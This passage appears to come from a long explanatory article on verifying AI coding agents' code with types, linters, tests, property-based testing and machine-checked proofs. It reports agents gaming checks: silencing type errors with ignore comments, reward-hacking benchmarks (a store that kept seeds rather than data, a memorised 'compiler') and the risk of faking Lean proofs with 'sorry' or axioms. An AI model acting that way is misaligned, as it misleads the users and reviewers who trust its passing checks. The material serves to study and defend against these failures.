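Types clearly added overhead here. But every run in these four set-ups passed its tests, so the type checkers had no failures to prevent, and we can't tell from this experiment whether their benefits would outweigh the overhead on a harder task. Endoh, who helps develop Ruby, warns readers of possible bias and acknowledges that types may matter more in larger programs.

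Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, found that a model's familiarity with a language also affects how many tokens it uses. They gave five models 100 programming problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. After they controlled for difficulty, the choice of language still had a significant effect on token use. The effect was largest for OCaml, which has strict types but is also much rarer in training data than Python. In unfamiliar languages, agents repeatedly wrote programs that didn't compile, and sometimes avoided the problem by writing a prototype in Python first. They also wasted tokens revising solutions that already passed, which type systems don't cause.

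Agents can evidently build substantial programs in either kind of language. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), Claude Code and Codex wrote 34 chess engines in 17 languages, including at least one working engine with many features in each language.

The best hint that types help comes from a company's records. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) measured the share of changes to a production codebase that were fixes, before and after the company switched from Claude Opus to a GLM model on its own machines. The share rose from 42% to 63% in TypeScript and from 48% to 87% in Python. The study attributes the smaller rise in TypeScript to the compiler catching some of the new model's errors while the agent was still working, so they never needed a separate fix. That is plausible, but the company didn't assign the same tasks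 to both languages, and the Python work may have been harder for the new model. The figures also don't show that weaker models always gain most from a compiler, and Kjellberg and colleagues found no correlation between a model's size and its gain in the C experiment.

### False alarms that break working code

In the earlier calculation about checks on a 100-step task, false alarms did little harm because of the assumption that an agent whose correct step was rejected would try again with the same odds of success. Real agents treat the alarm as true and change the code.

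Lunghi and colleagues saw this with web applications whose specification required the server to accept connections from outside its container. An analyser rule flags that setting as risky. The models were instructed to follow the analyser only where it didn't conflict with the task, but they removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, so the tests could no longer reach the application. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's applications that worked fell from 66% to 48%.

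Blyth and colleagues print a smaller example, apparently without noticing that the model's fix breaks the code. GPT-4o had written a function to count the rows in a database table, with the table's name inserted directly into the query. Bandit correctly flagged this as a way for an attacker to inject commands. The model replaced the name with a placeholder, and the alert went away. But the database, SQLite, accepts placeholders only for values, not for table names, so the new function would print an error message and return nothing for every table.

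An instruction in the prompt was evidently not enough to prevent this kind of damage. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out alerts that contradict the specification before the model sees them, though somebody has to recognise the contradiction. They also suggest using only rules whose violations can be fixed locally, such as by replacing an unsafe XML parser, which did more good than harm with two of their three models.

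As another safeguard, Blyth and colleagues' loop keeps a revision only if its overall score is at least as good as before, and it gives the worst possible score to any program that fails its tests. If the original row-counting function passed its tests, this rule should reject the broken replacement. The rule is sensible for any agent that acts on linter warnings.

### Silencing the check

An agent can also make an error message disappear without fixing anything. In TypeScript, it can give a value the type `any`, which switches off type checking for that value, or add a comment that tells the compiler to ignore the next line. Python's type checkers support similar comments. In Rust, an `unsafe` block allows operations that the compiler can't verify, such as reading from an arbitrary memory address.

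In `is_int`, the agent could write `parseInt(num as any, 10)`. This would do no harm, because JavaScript converts the number to text anyway. But whatever a program computes from an `any` value usually escapes type checking too, so a later and more serious error may go unreported. A total ban on these escape hatches would also block the legitimate uses that programmers have for all of them.

In *AgenticTyper* (2026), a system that adds TypeScript types to old JavaScript projects, agents inserted ignore comments. One remedy lets the agent mark a suspected bug for a person to review instead. Another compares the compiled program before and after each edit. TypeScript removes all types when it compiles, so adding types should leave the output unchanged, and any difference means the agent has altered what the program does. The comparison stops an agent from rewriting working code to satisfy the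 type checker, but it can't detect an ignore comment, which has no effect on the running program.

*LACUNA* (2026) instead limits the agent's options through types. A running Scala program can request a piece of code from a model, and the compiler checks that code against a required type before any of it runs. Because the surrounding program sets the type, the model can't loosen it to get its code accepted.

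A project can also set its linter to reject `any` and comments that suppress checks, and a Rust project can add one line that makes the compiler reject every `unsafe` block. These rules only hold if the agent can't edit the file that contains them. DAPLab's *vibe coding needs policy enforcement* (2026) attributes many hidden faults in agents' code to rules that aren't binding, and argues that a system should extract the relevant policies from the agent's instructions and enforce them.

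### Enforced conventions or more scaffolding?

Software companies have long managed large teams with access control, network policies and coding conventions that tools enforce. In *Steerability via constraints*, an ICML workshop paper, Winninger (2026) argues that the same methods suit coding agents and use fewer tokens than elaborate scaffolding, such as long instruction files and servers that feed the agent extra context. A linter's rule takes up space in the prompt only when the agent breaks it, whereas an instruction file takes up space even when it isn't needed, and the model may still ignore it.

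In the proposed system, the agent works in a virtual machine that can reach only a short list of websites. It can read the original codebase but has to work on a copy, and a person decides which changes to bring back. The coding conventions are stricter than those of most Python projects. For instance, data structures can't change after they're created, and functions that only calculate must be separate from those that use files or models.

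Winninger tested one part of this, whether the conventions make code easier to review. A small model, Gemma 4 e4b, looked for 11 deliberate backdoors in a 500-line Python program. It reviewed ordinary and constrained versions of the program, with or without a short tool that looks up documentation.

| What the reviewer saw | Backdoors found | Flags that were right | Average text per function |
|---|---|---|---|
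| Ordinary code | 6 of 11 | 100% | 1,300 characters |
| Ordinary code with the tool | 9 of 11 | 100% | 2,800 characters |
| Constrained code | 9 of 11 | 89% | 3,300 characters |
| Constrained code with the tool | 10 of 11 | 96% | 6,000 characters |

The result is encouraging but fragile, as Winninger acknowledges. In an earlier version with eight backdoors and a single pass over each function, the reviewer found five in the ordinary code and only four in the constrained code with the tool. The experiment also didn't measure whether agents write better code under these conventions, or compare the conventions' token use with that of scaffolding. The best result required the reviewer to read more than four times as much text per function as the worst. The claim about tokens is therefore still untested, though it is reasonable for rules that a linter can check on its own.

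Such rules missed one of the backdoors, in a function that was supposed to combine test scores by category but worked only if scores from the same category were next to each other. The sample data was in that order, so the tests passed, and the types were correct. The reviewer found the fault only in the constrained version, where the documentation beside the function said that it accepts scores in any order. The linters and type checkers couldn't use that sentence, because it described what the function was for. A property-based test that shuffled the scores could have checked automatically that their order didn't matter.

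## Why is passing the tests not enough?

The score-combining function in Winninger's experiment passed its tests because the sample data happened to be in the right order. Any test suite can miss a bug this way, because it covers only some inputs. Coding agents rely on tests more than on any other check of whether code works, so the case for stronger checks depends largely on what tests miss.

### A test suite is a sample

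Suppose a program is wrong on a fraction ε of its possible inputs, and each of k tests picks an input at random. The chance that the program passes them all is

P(all k tests pass) = (1 − ε)ᵏ

*AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues) gives the example of a program that fails on one input in 10,000, which passes 1,000 random tests about 90% of the time. A 95% chance of catching the bug would take about 30,000 tests.

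Programmers usually choose tests deliberately. One well-chosen input, such as [-3, -1] for `largest`, can be as useful as thousands of random ones, but somebody has to think of it. Amrollahi and colleagues recall that the binary search in Java's standard library had a bug for nearly a decade. The code found the middle of a range by adding the two ends and halving the sum, and nobody had tested it on a list long enough for the sum to be too big for Java's ordinary whole numbers and come out negative.

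Adding tests to an old benchmark shows how many faulty programs the original tests missed. HumanEval+ has the same 164 exercises as HumanEval but more tests. Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write ten Dafny programs for each exercise, and their pipeline translated the programs into Python. Of the translated programs, 92.6% passed the HumanEval tests and 77.4% passed the larger set. At least 249 of the 1,519 programs that passed the original tests, or about one in six, therefore failed the larger set. This share could differ for a model that writes Python directly.

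### Audits of repository benchmarks

SWE-bench gives agents real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agent writes a patch, which counts as correct if it passes the developers' tests, which the agent can't see. Several teams have checked the accuracy of this grading on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks.

*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three systems in which 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests in two stages. It first generated tests for code that a patch affects but the old tests never run. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and added tests to reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the stronger suite rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or about 20%. All 30 leading entries changed rank.

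In *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 attempted all 500 tasks, and 85.0% of its patches passed the tests. For each passing patch, a language model then tried to write a new test that the patch would fail and the developers' fix would pass. It succeeded for nearly a third of the passing patches, which left only 58.2% of the 500.

These three figures don't show a trend, because the studies examined different patches and used different methods. The last probably overestimates how many patches are wrong, since a patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be right. For example, if a bug report doesn't say whether an empty search should return an empty list or nothing, a test that requires the developers' choice will reject a correct patch that makes the other choice. *SWE-ABS* found this fault in its own new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed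 those tests before counting.

The original tests have the same fault. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an audit in which OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 tasks that models solved inconsistently. They found some tests that required one particular implementation and others that checked requirements missing from the bug report. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a corrected version of a second benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, that revised 102 of 731 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. A test suite can evidently be too weak and too strict at once, and adding tests to catch more incorrect code can also make it reject more correct code.

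### The database that didn't store its data

An agent that revises its code until the tests pass can end up with a program that passes for the wrong reason. If the only tests of `largest` are [5, 3, 7] and [2, 9], a program that checks for those two lists and returns 7 and 9 will pass. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose. It can happen without any intent to cheat, because if a shortcut is easier to find than a real solution and both pass the tests, the agent may well find the shortcut first.

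In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) used agents to build key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. After about a dozen rounds without progress, one store suddenly became about six times faster on a standard benchmark. A surprised human reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads data.

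The benchmark computed each value from its key and a small seed. The agent noticed this, so its store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on every read. The recomputed values matched what the benchmark had written, so the correctness tests passed. The whole workload fitted in memory because the store no longer held the values.

Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells this as the story of an agent that stopped storing data. Strictly, the agent still stored the seeds, but the database would have been useless for any data that the benchmark's formula couldn't generate.

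The agent hadn't broken a written rule. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues say that few people would think to state that a store must store the values it receives: "certainly we didn't!" The requirements left something out, which they call a "requirement gap", and the test data was predictable in a way that real data is not, which they call a "model gap". "Model" here means the assumptions about the world, not the AI. They argue that a proof closes neither gap, because it covers only the stated requirements under the assumed conditions.

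That is right in general, but a proof could have helped here. If the specification had required a read to return the last value written, whatever that value was, the trick would have failed, because 16 bytes can't encode every possible longer value. The trick would have passed only if the proof had also assumed the benchmark's predictable values.

In another run, the agent used each key directly as a position in an array. This was fast and gave correct answers on the test data, where the keys were closely packed whole numbers. With most real keys, two entries could land in the same position, and the store would silently return wrong data.

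Liu and colleagues recommend unpredictable values and keys that are scrambled again for every run. They also added an auditor, another agent that periodically reads the code for tricks and writes new tests against them. With the auditor in place, their system built a store for each of 18 configurations, and every store passed all its tests and ran faster than the best existing database they compared it with. But the auditor can't write a test against a trick it doesn't recognise, and it was a person who caught the sixfold jump.

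Sometimes a warning is enough to change what an agent does. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, the blogger danluu describes an agent that spent a month speeding up a regex engine, which searches text for patterns. The engine was heavily tuned to the public benchmark until danluu told the agent that a hidden one existed. The agent then made its optimisations general enough for the engine to perform passably on both.

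### How often agents exploit tests

Rates of outright exploitation vary widely between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 0.9% for GPT-4o, and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which sometimes tried to change the constraints it was given on harder tasks. These models are all old now, and the rates may not carry over to newer ones.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports far larger numbers, though it measures something broader. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test might need all three in one query. Agents passed nearly all the visible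 tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones.

Among the worst runs, larger programs had bigger gaps. The gap that one run in ten exceeded grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them, and letting agents keep revising didn't reliably help. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) tested six models on building whole projects and also found that they consistently did better on public tests than on stricter ones.

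Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the difference a "reward hacking gap", which is misleading because the gap also includes every unintentional bug in how features interact. At least one blatant exploit contributed to it, a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But most models had low exploit rates in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which suggests that unintentional bugs make up much of the gap. The cause hardly matters to someone deciding whether to trust a passing suite, but it does affect the remedy. Hiding some tests prevents models from memorising them, while catching unintentional bugs requires tests with more varied inputs.

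### Properties that try thousands of inputs

Property-based testing, which checks a general rule on generated inputs, is a middle way between a few examples and a proof. For a key-value store, the natural rule is that reading a key returns the last value written under it. With Hypothesis, one can write it like this:

```
@given(st.lists(st.tuples(st.integers(), st.binary())))
def test_read_returns_last_write(writes):
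    store = Store()
    expected = {}
    for key, value in writes:
        store.put(key, value)
        expected[key] = value
    for key in expected:
        assert store.get(key) == expected[key]
```

The first line makes Hypothesis generate random lists of writes, each with a whole number as its key and arbitrary bytes as its value. The test sends every write to both the store under test and `expected`, an ordinary Python dictionary, then checks that the two agree on every key. The store that kept only seeds would almost certainly fail the first time the test wrote a few arbitrary bytes, because it would return the benchmark's value instead.

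The store that used keys as array positions might well pass. Suppose its array has 2²⁰ positions, about a million, and the generator picks keys uniformly at random. About one pair of keys in a million will share a position. A hundred lists of ten keys contain 4,500 pairs, so they have about a 0.4% chance of catching the bug. A single list of 10,000 keys contains about 50 million pairs and is almost certain to catch it. As with `largest`, the generator matters as well as the rule, but here long lists expose the bug.

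Fuzzing, a close relative, runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and, in its simplest form, detects only crashes. That requires no specification, but it would not detect `largest` returning 0. A fuzzer can detect wrong answers if it can compare the program's outputs with a reference, such as the outputs of an older version. *Agentic Verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends this comparison when an agent replaces an existing system, and argues that such checks now take little effort because one can ask an agent for them.

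Agents can write true properties of existing code, at least with some help. For *SWE-Proof*, agents wrote general statements about functions that a patch uses but doesn't change, for example that one mode of a plotting function returns exactly the points it received, in order. A fuzzer tested the statements on random inputs and on cases an agent had devised, and any statement that failed went back for revision. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote such statements as part of its own specifications. Auditing models that could run the real functions found fault with these statements in at most 5% of specifications.

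A true property may still be too weak to catch much, like the sorting property that a function can satisfy by always returning an empty list. Properties of new code are also riskier than properties of old code, because the agent has no working function to check them against. If it misunderstands the task, it can put the same mistake into both the code and the property. *The Specification Spectrum*, from Imperial College London, cites work by Maaz and colleagues that used Claude and property-based testing to look for bugs in Python software. That work tested existing packages, though, so the agent had working code to start from.

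### Should benchmarks demand proofs?

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should require a machine-checked proof as well as passing tests. They give two main reasons. No finite test suite can prove a program correct on every input. And once every model passes, a benchmark is no longer useful for ranking them or guiding their training.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 were tested on two sets of small problems in Lean, VERINA and VeriBench. Each problem came with a formal specification and tests. The model wrote a program and had up to three retries to get it past Lean's type checker. If the program passed the tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove that it met the specification. If those failed, the model had up to 50 more to prove that the program did not meet it, by finding an input on which the program was wrong.

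| Outcome | *VERINA*, Claude Opus 4.6 | *VERINA*, GPT-5.1 | VeriBench, Claude Opus 4.6 | VeriBench, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Passed the tests, proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the tests, proved neither way | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |
| Failed the tests | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
| Never got past the type checker | 37 | 45 | 32 | 57 |
| Total | 189 | 189 | 153 | 153 |

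On *VERINA*, Claude Opus 4.6 could prove only 29 of its 142 test-passing programs correct. But neither of the two models tested proved any test-passing program wrong, and Amrollahi and colleagues concede that most of the undecided ones are probably right. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the tests let bad programs through. It shows that the two models, both now several versions old, were much better at writing correct code than at proving it correct. Amrollahi and colleagues think this is still a concern, because a user gets code with no machine-checked reason to trust it.

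Their other evidence comes from six bugs in SWE-bench projects that the projects' own tests had missed. One was in a function in SymPy, a mathematics library. The function lists the derangements of a sequence, which are the reorderings that leave no item in its original place. The faulty code compared each candidate with the sorted sequence instead of the original. Given [1, 0], it accepted the unchanged [1, 0] as a derangement because each item differs from the one in the same position in the sorted version, [0, 1]. A short Lean specification rejects the old code and accepts the fix.

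A single test on an unsorted list or a property-based test would also have caught this bug. Amrollahi and colleagues wrote the specification after the bug was known, and they chose the six cases for clarity from about twenty attempts. The specification is also one-sided, because a function that rejected every candidate would satisfy it. The case shows that a short formal rule can cover every input (the six had a median length of 28 lines), but not that anyone would have written the right rule in advance.

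The argument is stronger for benchmarks than for everyday work. Experts can write and review a benchmark's specification once and reuse it for every later model, but most features a user requests would need their own specification. A benchmark scored only by proofs would also mix two skills, since a model that wrote perfect code but couldn't prove it correct would score zero. Amrollahi and colleagues ask for proofs in addition to tests, not as a replacement.

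### What tests do better

Tests take little effort to write and run, and they need no formal language. A shop owner who has never programmed can say that a £40 order with a 10% discount should come to £36, and can tell at a glance whether a test checks for that result. Few such owners could check a logical formula covering every combination of discounts. Krentsel and colleagues note that people often find it easier to judge a concrete example than to state the rule behind it, and that they refine what they want after seeing a program behave unexpectedly. An example can therefore capture a user's wishes better than a formula they can't read.

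Tests also run the real program. The proofs in *SWE-Proof* cover a translation of the changed code into a prover's language, and agents and generated tests have to check that the translation matches the Python in the repository. An ordinary test needs no translation, and it can reveal a wrong setting or a library that doesn't behave as documented. Tests can also catch faults in code that has passed a proof. Between 11% and 15% of the fully verified Rust programs from Vempaty and colleagues' pipeline failed hidden tests.

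## Can agents prove that their code is correct?

A proof can rule out the rare failures that tests miss, but for decades proofs took so much work that hardly anyone wrote them. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives the example of seL4, the small core of an operating system. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C, and proving it correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof and half a person-day per line of code. Agents can now write many proofs in minutes, though mostly for much smaller programs and from a specification someone else supplied.

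### Solvers and kernels

One way to get a machine-checked proof is to use a verifier, such as Dafny, or Verus for Rust code. The verifier reads the code with its specification and annotations and generates proof obligations, logical statements that must all be true if the code is right. For `largest`, one obligation is that if the running maximum is in the list before a pass through the loop, it is still in the list afterwards. The verifier sends each obligation to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that would make the statement false. If the solver proves that none exist, the obligation holds.

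The solver still needs annotations such as loop invariants, and according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), writing them takes a knowledge of logic that most developers lack. Solvers are also unpredictable. Langley (2026) writes in *We have proof automation now* that in F*, another language that relies on a solver, it's very easy to write something that keeps the solver running for hours. Regular users develop an intuition for what the solver can handle and write their code accordingly.

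The other route uses a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq). A person or an agent writes commands called tactics, such as "use induction on x", and the proof assistant expands them into a complete chain of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks every step, so if a bug in a tactic produces an invalid step, the kernel rejects it.

The kernel also makes the result easier to trust. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, point out that anyone can recheck a Lean proof from the file alone, whereas a pass from Verus is a solver result that nobody can recheck outside Verus. They make a Lean-based verifier, so they have an interest in making this point, but the difference is real. Kernel-checked proofs usually take more writing. CompCert, a C compiler that its developers proved correct in Rocq, has eight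 times as many lines of proof as of compiler code, by Dafny's count.

### An attempt, an error and a repair

An agent can work on a proof in the same kind of loop it uses for tests. One of the functions that Serbanuta and colleagues had an agent prove correct reverses the digits of a whole number, so that 123 becomes 321. If the reversed number is too big for 32 bits, the function must return 0. Leaving out negative numbers, the heart of the Rust code is this loop:

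```
let mut cur = x;
let mut res = 0;
while cur != 0 {
    res = res * 10 + cur % 10;  // return 0 if this is too big
    cur = cur / 10;
}
```

Each pass takes the last digit off `cur` and puts it on the end of `res`. For 123, the pair (`cur`, `res`) goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321).

The specification uses a reference function, here called rev(cur, res), which moves the remaining digits from cur to res by the same rule but uses numbers of unlimited size. The required answer is rev(x, 0). To prove that the loop returns it, the agent needs a loop invariant.

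Suppose the agent first tries "`cur` and `res` are never negative". This is true, and every pass preserves it, but when the loop ends it implies only that the answer isn't negative. Lean reports the goal that remains unproved, namely that `res` equals rev(x, 0). The error tells the agent that its invariant is too weak. The agent then adds a second part:

rev(cur, res) = rev(x, 0)

In words, finishing the job from here would still give the right answer. The proof now has three parts:

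1. At the start, `cur` is x and `res` is 0, so the two sides are identical.
2. Each pass moves one digit exactly as rev does, so the left side keeps its value. Both rev(123, 0) and rev(12, 3) are 321.
3. At the end `cur` is 0, so rev has no digits left to move and simply gives `res`. Therefore `res` equals rev(x, 0).

The failed first attempt is invented, but Claude Opus 5.5 did find the repaired invariant. It needed three official checks and about two minutes, and added about 150 lines of Lean. This case was fairly easy because the reference function works almost exactly as the loop does. The specification for `largest` describes the answer but gives no method for finding it, so the agent has to connect that description to the method the code uses.

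An unproved goal can also mean that the code is wrong. If a version of `largest` starts at 0, no invariant will let the agent prove it correct. In the experiment by Serbanuta and colleagues, the agent wasn't allowed to change the code, so it could only return the theorem and explain why it thought the theorem was false. An agent that also writes the code can fix either the code or the proof.

### Why a false proof does little harm

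Kleppmann argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, even though they make things up, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again. A wrong proof therefore wastes only some time and money, whereas wrong code that gets past the tests goes into use. Nobody has to read the 150 lines of proof about reversing digits either, because, as Langley notes, once the statement is right, it matters only that a proof exists.

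This argument assumes that the agent can't change the statement or avoid the check. Lean has a command, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof. It lets people work on one part at a time, but a finished proof mustn't depend on it. An agent could also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and use it to derive any result. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore added a gate after the loop that accepts a proof only if the theorem's statement is byte-for-byte identical to the original and the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. They then rechecked every accepted proof in a clean copy of the project.

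Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, warns that AI-generated Lean code needs some tests before "checked in Lean" means much. In many cases nobody has run these tests systematically. One example is OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code.

The checker can also be faulty. Xena mentions a soundness bug in Lean, meaning one that could let a false statement through. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean putting its blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof. The cause was a bug in a text-cutting function outside the kernel, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Kleppmann's description of the checker as "itself verified" and virtually impossible to fool was therefore a little too strong. But finding a bug in Lean to exploit is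 much harder for an agent than finding a gap in a test suite.

### From 14% to every problem in five months

When Claude Code was new, Galois reported with some surprise in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that it could complete many complex proof steps but needed a human "project manager" to guide it. Amrollahi and colleagues later tested Claude Opus 4.6 on *VERINA*, where it could prove the correctness of only about a fifth of its programs that passed the tests.

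*VeriContest* (May 2026) is a set of about a thousand competitive-programming problems in Rust, each with a formal specification, a correct program and a proof in Verus. The best model at the time, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 92% of the problems at the first attempt. When it was given the specification and a correct program, it wrote a proof that Verus accepted for only 14% of the problems.

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, June 2026) describes a system that revises its work in response to the verifier's errors. The system verified 725 of the 782 programs (92.7%) in DafnyBench, an older benchmark. That is 6.5 percentage points above the best earlier result in the paper's comparison.

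Then in October Serbanuta and colleagues reported proofs for every problem in *VeriContest*. They translated the Rust programs and specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove them. Three agents in parallel took about 35 hours, and the run cost $1,792. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check, and none needed more than seven checks, though the agents could run Lean privately without limit between them.

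The jump from 14% to 100% could have several causes, because the model, the feedback and the prover all changed. To separate them, Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the benchmark's original task, in Verus, on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 18 (36%) on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. Its first-attempt rate on these long problems was more than twice GPT-5.5's rate on the whole set, so the model had evidently improved, and error messages accounted for most of the remaining gain. Switching to Lean seems to have mattered much less.

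The Verus proofs had been public since May, however, so Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, may have been trained on them. There were no Lean proofs to train on, but the model might have reused a useful invariant from the Verus version.

Smaller models can do much of this work. Serbanuta and colleagues gave nine models ten of the theorems at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. These are the results for six of the models.

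| Model | Proved at lowest effort | Proved at highest effort | Cost per proof at highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $1.04 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | $0.22 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $0.49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $3.57 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $7.97 |

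The old and new Haiku models performed strikingly differently, though the sample was only ten theorems, few of them hard. In a second run over the whole benchmark, GPT-6 Luna tried each theorem first, and Claude Opus 5.5 took over when Luna failed. Luna proved 1,146 of the 1,325 theorems, and the recorded cost fell to $643, which excludes some Luna sessions with no cost data.

Competition problems are short and self-contained, and they have definite answers, so these results don't show that an agent can prove a payment system correct for a few dollars.

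### Writing the specification as well

Proving that given code meets a given specification is only part of the job. Somebody has to write the specification too, and *VeriContest* tested that separately. GPT-5.5's scores, as Serbanuta and colleagues report them, were:

| Task | Solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Write the code from the description | 92.18% |
| Write the specification from the description | 48.31% |
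| Prove that given code meets a given specification | 13.95% |
| Do all three from the description | 5.29% |

If success at each of the three tasks were independent, the chance of managing all three would be 0.9218 × 0.4831 × 0.1395, or about 6%, close to the measured 5.29%. If every proof succeeded, as in October, but the model wrote code and specifications no better than GPT-5.5 did in May, the combined rate would rise only to about 45%, and nearly all the remaining failures would come from specifications. Newer models probably write better specifications, but the October run didn't test this, because the agents only restated expert-reviewed specifications they were given. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how much of their result applies to their customers' code, where the specifications must be written from scratch.

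An intermediate approach is to give the agent a specification and have it write both the code and the proof. Breen and colleagues built a benchmark of 250 competition-style problems for this task. Their system did substantially better on it than GPT-5.5 alone, but they found that verification and ordinary tests measured different aspects of the programs.

In larger projects, people have mostly kept control of the specifications. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, used agents to prove 22 theorems in Rocq about part of a widely used compression library. Over 1,595 sessions, the team decided the statement of each theorem, while the agents constructed the proofs and carried through changes that a person had approved. The work also exposed a case of undefined behaviour in the C code.

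Agents can still help with the specification. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), agents wrote most of the proof scripts, and the researchers reviewed about 500 lines of definitions by hand. The agents found that one specification allowed behaviour that the simpler reference design ruled out, gave examples, and proposed the correct fix.

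### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

The largest project so far avoided most of the specification work by starting from existing tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, in which Claude proved properties of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually fuzzes open-source software, so they had already been tested on a great many random inputs.

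A fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that takes arbitrary bytes and passes them to the library, for example as an image to decode. A successful run shows only that the program didn't crash on those bytes. The project proved a theorem about all inputs under 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the proven property as a normal exit, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million inputs under that limit, so fuzzing could never try more than a tiny fraction of them.

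OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, with around 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions. That is about 33 lines of proof per machine instruction, whereas seL4 needed 23 per line of C, even though one line of C often compiles to several instructions. Nobody could read all of this proof code, but that isn't necessary if the theorems state the right properties and the checker works.

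While building the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library that reads XML files. The project also compared the two methods on seven planted bugs. Random tests reportedly missed five, and proof missed none. Seven is a small sample, but if the planted bugs caused crashes, proof should catch them all, since a correct checker can't accept a proof that a program never crashes if some input crashes it.

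The guarantee covers only the chosen entry points, not everything a library can do. It also applies only to programs compiled for RISC-V processors, while most servers and laptops use x86 or Arm. A version compiled for x86 would have most of the same source-level bugs fixed, but the proof wouldn't apply to it. The proof is about a mathematical model of the processor and Linux that leaves out threads, libraries that load while the program runs, and faulty hardware.

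Proofs about compiled code are larger, but they remove the need to trust the compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, adds that one model of the processor can serve programs from many languages. A week after Anthropic's study, Leip's security firm, Zellic, published a proof about a complete Linux program on x86, which is notably harder to model than RISC-V. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, replies that one must still trust a great deal, because somebody has to check that the models of the processor and of Linux match the real things.

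A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers, as `largest` does. Anthropic and Theorem attempted to prove fuller correctness in two cases. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust, with a Verus proof that it matches a formal account of how Python behaves. To check that account, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and ordinary Python. The two agreed 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known edge cases.

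### A verified library on an unverified runtime

Software with a proof usually runs on top of software without one. The lean-zip project is a version of zlib written in Lean, where the same language serves for both the program and its proofs. *log who watches the watchers* quotes one of its main theorems, which in plain words reads:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data, for any data under one gigabyte and any compression level

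This rules out every bug that would lose or corrupt a file between packing and unpacking, but a pair of functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it.

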